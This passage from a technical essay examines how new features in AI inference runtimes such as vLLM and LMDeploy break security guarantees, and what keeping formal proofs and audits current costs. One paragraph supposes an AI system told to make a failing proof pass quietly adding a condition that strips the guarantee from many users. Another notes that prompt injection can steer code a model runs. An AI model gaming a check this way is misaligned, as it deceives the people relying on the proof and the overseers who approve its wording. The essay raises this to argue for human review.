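| No security check uses `assert` | No | No | No | Yes |
| For every model type, a booby-trapped repository fails to run its code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the test also runs in optimised mode |

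vLLM already had a function that could have served as the single entry point. The start-up code called it, but it passed the request straight to Transformers without checking the permission. Putting the check there would have stopped the start-up flaw, and a ban on calling Transformers' loader directly would have exposed the configuration class.

The check would still have missed the two files with the hardcoded permission, because they called higher-level Transformers functions that do their own loading. To catch those, the check would have to be inside the Transformers function that finally loads the code, and ignore whatever permission the caller supplies. vLLM's developers don't maintain Transformers, so they would have to replace that function when the server starts and confirm after every Transformers update that the replacement still works.

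The assertion flaw would remain. vLLM's general function for importing code by name does no checking of its own, and about 20 places in the code call it. Bandit and Ruff, two tools that scan Python code, both have a rule that flags assertions, but the rule doesn't distinguish security checks from routine sanity checks, so developers may well switch it off. A better design restricts the model file to a fixed list of activation functions, so that text in the file is never used as an import name.

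The booby-trapped test comes closest to covering all four flaws, which no single scanning rule in the table does. For each model type, the project would make a tiny repository in which every field that can name code names a harmless program that writes a file. The test loads the repository with the permission off and fails if the file appears. If the project requires such a repository for every new model type, the test's coverage grows with the features, although it would still miss a field that nobody knew could name code.

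### Why new features weaken old guarantees

Guarantees seem to break most often when a new code path leaves out an existing check, as with the separate identity checks in OpenClaw's messaging channels. A larger example appeared in vLLM 0.22.0, when a front end written in Rust began to accept requests over gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs. vLLM's Python code limits how many candidate tokens a client can ask about in one request. According to the largely machine-written summaries in vuln.today's *Vllm*, the Rust code didn't repeat that limit. A client could ask about 2³¹ candidates, which wrapped to a negative value and crashed the engine. The front end also lacked two other checks, and version 0.24.0 added all three.

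A new type of action can leave a guarantee true but much less useful, as a shell action would do to the proof about PocketFlow. The same can happen with an inference runtime such as vLLM, which has an option that lets a model run Python code in a Docker container. Its security guide warns that this container can reach the host's network by default and that a prompt injection may influence the code. With that option on, an operator can no longer assume that a misled model can only produce bad text.

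New dependencies bring their own flaws. Until version 0.32.0, vLLM let the image library Pillow choose a decoder based on the bytes of an uploaded file. A client could label a file in EPS, a print graphics format, as a PNG, and Pillow would pass it to Ghostscript, a separate program. If the host had a version of Ghostscript with a flaw known since 2024, the file could run commands on the server. The finders demonstrated this in the image-loading code, but they checked the path from a network request to that code only by reading it.

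Sometimes a feature breaks an assumption that other code relies on. Pillow refuses to decode enormous images, which protects a server's memory. The files supporting Nemotron-VL switched that limit off for the whole process as soon as Python imported them, so a developer reviewing another model's image code would have seen nothing wrong. Caching can fail in a similar way. A cache salt is meant to keep customers' caches apart, but until version 0.31.0, a customer who supplied an image ID or salt that collided with someone else's could receive results cached for that person's request.

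Options that are safe separately can also be dangerous in combination. vLLM has a setting that forbids insecure serialisation, but it didn't apply to a shared-memory cache. If an operator combined that cache with the endpoints for large deployments, a client could still get the server to load pickled data of the client's choosing and run code. Version 0.32.0 fixed this.

The model-code permission had a problem of this kind even when it worked. An operator who sets `--trust-remote-code` has presumably looked at one revision of the repository. Until version 0.31.0, a request to `/tokenize`, which needs no API key, could choose a different revision for some of the code. An attacker who could add a revision to the repository could then run code on the server. In a related flaw, vLLM ignored the operator's chosen revision for some files of two audio and video models. This flaw didn't bypass the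 permission, but it let those files change without the operator's knowledge.

Documentation also has to keep up. vLLM's security guide lists `/inference/v1/generate` among the endpoints that require a key, but further down lists it among those an attacker can use without one. An auditor who needed a specification for the key check would have to ask the developers which list is right.

### Twenty features and a million configurations

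Suppose a runtime has 20 features that an operator can switch on or off. The number of pairs that might interact is

20 × 19 / 2 = 190,

and the number of possible configurations is

2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

At one minute each, testing every configuration would take two years. Adding one more feature would double that.

Testing the pairs takes far fewer runs, because each configuration tests one setting of all 190 pairs at once. Every pair has four possible settings (both off, both on, or either one on alone), and eight well-chosen configurations are enough to include all four for every pair, so a project could run them on each change. But to reveal a flaw, a test must also send the request that triggers it. The eight configurations could also miss flaws that need three features together, and there are 1,140 groups of three.

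A single proof can cover all the configurations by treating each option as an unknown value, as the PocketFlow proof does with the model's output, and showing that the property holds for every combination of values. This avoids the million separate runs, but every option that affects the property adds cases to the proof.

Removing features helps more than the numbers might suggest. A build with ten of the 20 features has only 45 pairs and 1,024 configurations.

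### What it costs to keep a proof current

The best-known figures on the work of updating a proof when code changes come from the seL4 operating system kernel. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes several changes made while the proof was under way. A new system call that combined a short sequence of existing ones took a day to write, and updating the proof took less than a person-week. Another change added interrupts and new memory structures, and the proof work took one and a half to two person-years.

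The developers added single-use permissions to reply to a message, which the kernel creates and deletes as it runs. This changed less than 5% of the code, but verifying the kernel again took about one person-year. The existing proof relied on strict conditions for creating and deleting permissions, and the new feature had to meet those conditions in many more places. Some of the conditions did not hold there, so the team had to change them and prove them again for the whole kernel.

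The size of a code change is a poor guide to how much proof work it requires. In an inference engine, a faster way to copy weights might need almost no new proof if it leaves the same bytes in memory. A feature that let two customers share part of a cache could be a few lines long and invalidate most of the argument that their data stays separate.

Amazon has limited the work of maintaining proofs by choosing components with stable specifications. *Continuous Formal Verification of Amazon s2n* (Chudnov et al., 2018) describes proofs about s2n, a library for encrypted connections. An automated tool redoes the proofs whenever the code changes, with little or no work from the developers. Most edits change how the code computes a result but not the result itself, because the verified cryptographic functions have published definitions that rarely change, whereas an inference engine's scheduler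 has no such standard.

For Cedar, a language for writing access rules, Amazon's developers separated the proof from the production code. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes how they prove properties of a model written in Lean and write a faster program in Rust. They run both on random inputs and compare the results. They found four bugs while writing proofs and 21 through random testing. A developer can speed up the Rust program without changing the proofs, but only the tests show that the program still matches the model.

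AI may considerably change the effort needed to maintain proofs. An AI system can discard a broken proof and write another, as long as the checker accepts it, without having to understand why the old argument failed, as a person repairing it would. But the 2026 projects described earlier mostly measured the first proof of a fixed version, so the effort of maintaining a proof through a year of releases is still largely unknown.

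The theorem's statement also needs protection when someone repairs the proof. Suppose a developer adds an option that lets the server load code without permission, which makes the old theorem false. An AI system told to make the proof pass could add the condition "if the new option is off". That might be right, or it might remove the guarantee for half the users without their noticing. Because the statement has to change, locking the specification doesn't solve the problem, and a person has to approve the new wording.

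### Designs that leave less to recheck

Projects can choose among four broad remedies, and can combine them.

| Remedy | What needs rechecking after a new feature | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A small fixed core, with extensions confined outside it | The core, only if it or its interface changes | Slower communication and a narrower interface for extensions |
| Separate builds with fewer features | Each build that includes the feature | More releases to maintain; some users need what a build leaves out |
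| Proofs rerun on every change | Whatever the change breaks | Computing time, and delays while someone repairs a proof |
| Claims that expire with a version | Everything, before anyone renews the claim | Users of new versions often have no current claim |

A fixed core works only if extensions can't interfere with it. vLLM's plugins don't meet this condition. An endpoint plugin runs inside the server and can replace the behaviour of an existing route by adding one with the same path. vLLM doesn't yet check for such conflicts, and according to its guide, operators should treat these plugins as part of the trusted code. The server sensibly loads only the plugins that the operator names, but a proof about the original routes would no longer hold if the operator installed a carelessly written one.

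Loading a model is a better place for a boundary. A separate process without network access or passwords could read the repository and return only weights and plain settings. Users would hardly notice the time spent communicating between processes, because loading happens once. The code that receives the data would need checking, as with a confined video decoder. A model whose custom code runs for every token would also have to stay in that separate process, which would slow every answer.

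A reduced build could make the model-code claim much easier to check. Many operators only use models that vLLM supports directly, so they never need to allow custom code. Their build could replace the function that loads code from repositories with one that always returns an error, and use the fixed list of activation functions. A hardcoded "true" would then have no effect, because the build couldn't load the code it permits. An auditor would check that the loading function is absent, which is much simpler than checking every path to it. Disabling a feature in the configuration is weaker, because another path could still reach its code.

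VeriSMo's proof takes about six minutes to rerun, which is short enough to do on every change. The staff time needed to repair a proof is a bigger problem, since a project that releases every two weeks can't wait a year for a repair. The project would have to hold the new feature back or ship it outside the proved part of the code.

Letting claims expire takes developers almost no work. The project attaches each claim to a commit and its dependencies, and the claim doesn't apply to a new version until someone renews it. This would have helped readers of OpenClaw's documentation, which repeated model-checking results without tying them to a release. But operators may learn to ignore a label that usually reads "expired", so expiry works best alongside automatic checks that can renew most claims within hours.

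For vLLM, a reduced build and the booby-trapped repositories look like the best first steps. Neither needs a prover, and together they address all four flaws in the table. A proof would be more worthwhile once the loading code is small and stable.

### The audited version or the urgent fix

An operator running an audited version will eventually learn of a serious flaw in it. The operator can then either upgrade to a version with unaudited code or keep running one with a known flaw.

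Attackers may leave very little time to decide. LMDeploy, an inference engine from Shanghai AI Laboratory, can fetch images from web addresses that users supply. It didn't check whether an address belonged to an internal machine, so a user could make the server request data from its own private network. GitHub listed the flaw in its main advisory database on 21 April 2026. Sysdig, a security company, set up a vulnerable server as a decoy, and its *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the listing.

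The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, trying to fetch the server's cloud credentials, probing for databases on the same machine, and testing a command that can disconnect parts of a larger deployment. No ready-made attack code was public, but the advisory named the file, the parameter and the missing check.

The 12-hour figure needs some care because LMDeploy's own repository had published the notice on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. It is also impossible to tell from one decoy how many real servers attackers reached, and Sysdig sells tools for detecting such attacks. Sysdig suggests that language models now help attackers turn advisories into working attacks. This is plausible, but its account contains no evidence that this attacker used one. Even three and a half days is much less than the month an audit might take.

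Upgrading can introduce new flaws. According to NVD, vLLM 0.22.0 fixed the assertion flaw, but it was also the first release with the Rust front end, which lacked three of the Python checks. An operator who upgraded for the fix and also exposed the new gRPC port would have removed one flaw but added three others. Leaving the port closed, which is the default, avoided those three. Not upgrading was no better as a general policy, since an operator who stayed on version 0.14.0 after the start-up fix would have kept both the hardcoded permission and the assertion flaw.

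Operators can often block an attack without changing the audited code. Running Python in its normal mode restores vLLM's assertion. For LMDeploy, Sysdig recommends either turning off the image features or putting a proxy in front of the server to remove image addresses. Restricting the server's outgoing connections would also help against similar undiscovered flaws.

Some workarounds give up the guarantee the operator wanted. For the hardcoded permission, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* advises loading only trusted models. That is good advice, but the permission exists so that operators can load a model without trusting its author's code.

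When no workaround fits, the operator can backport the fix, which means applying it alone to the audited version. The repairs to vLLM's permission were small enough to backport. The assertion fix replaces one statement, and the advisory for the hardcoded permission recommends changing one argument in each of two files. An auditor can read such a patch in minutes and rerun only the checks it affects. A larger fix may depend on other changes made since the audit, and backporting it without them can introduce bugs that neither the audited version nor the newer one had.

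Distributors do this work for their customers, but it takes time. NVD's record for the hardcoded permission flaw includes repaired builds for two product lines of Red Hat's AI Inference Server. The build numbers appear to be timestamps. If they are, Red Hat built the repaired version of the 3.3 line on 8 April 2026, 13 days after the flaw became public, and the repaired version of the older 3.2 line on 19 May, 54 days after. Customers on the older line would have needed a workaround in the meantime.

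If a backport isn't available in time, installing the new release is usually better for a server that strangers can reach, because attackers already know about the old flaw and would still have to find any new ones. The operator should then treat the audit's claims as lapsed until someone has rerun the checks. A server on a closed network that loads only a few known models can often wait for the backport. Operators can prepare by automating the audit's tests, so that a new release needs hours of checking before it goes live instead of another month-long audit.
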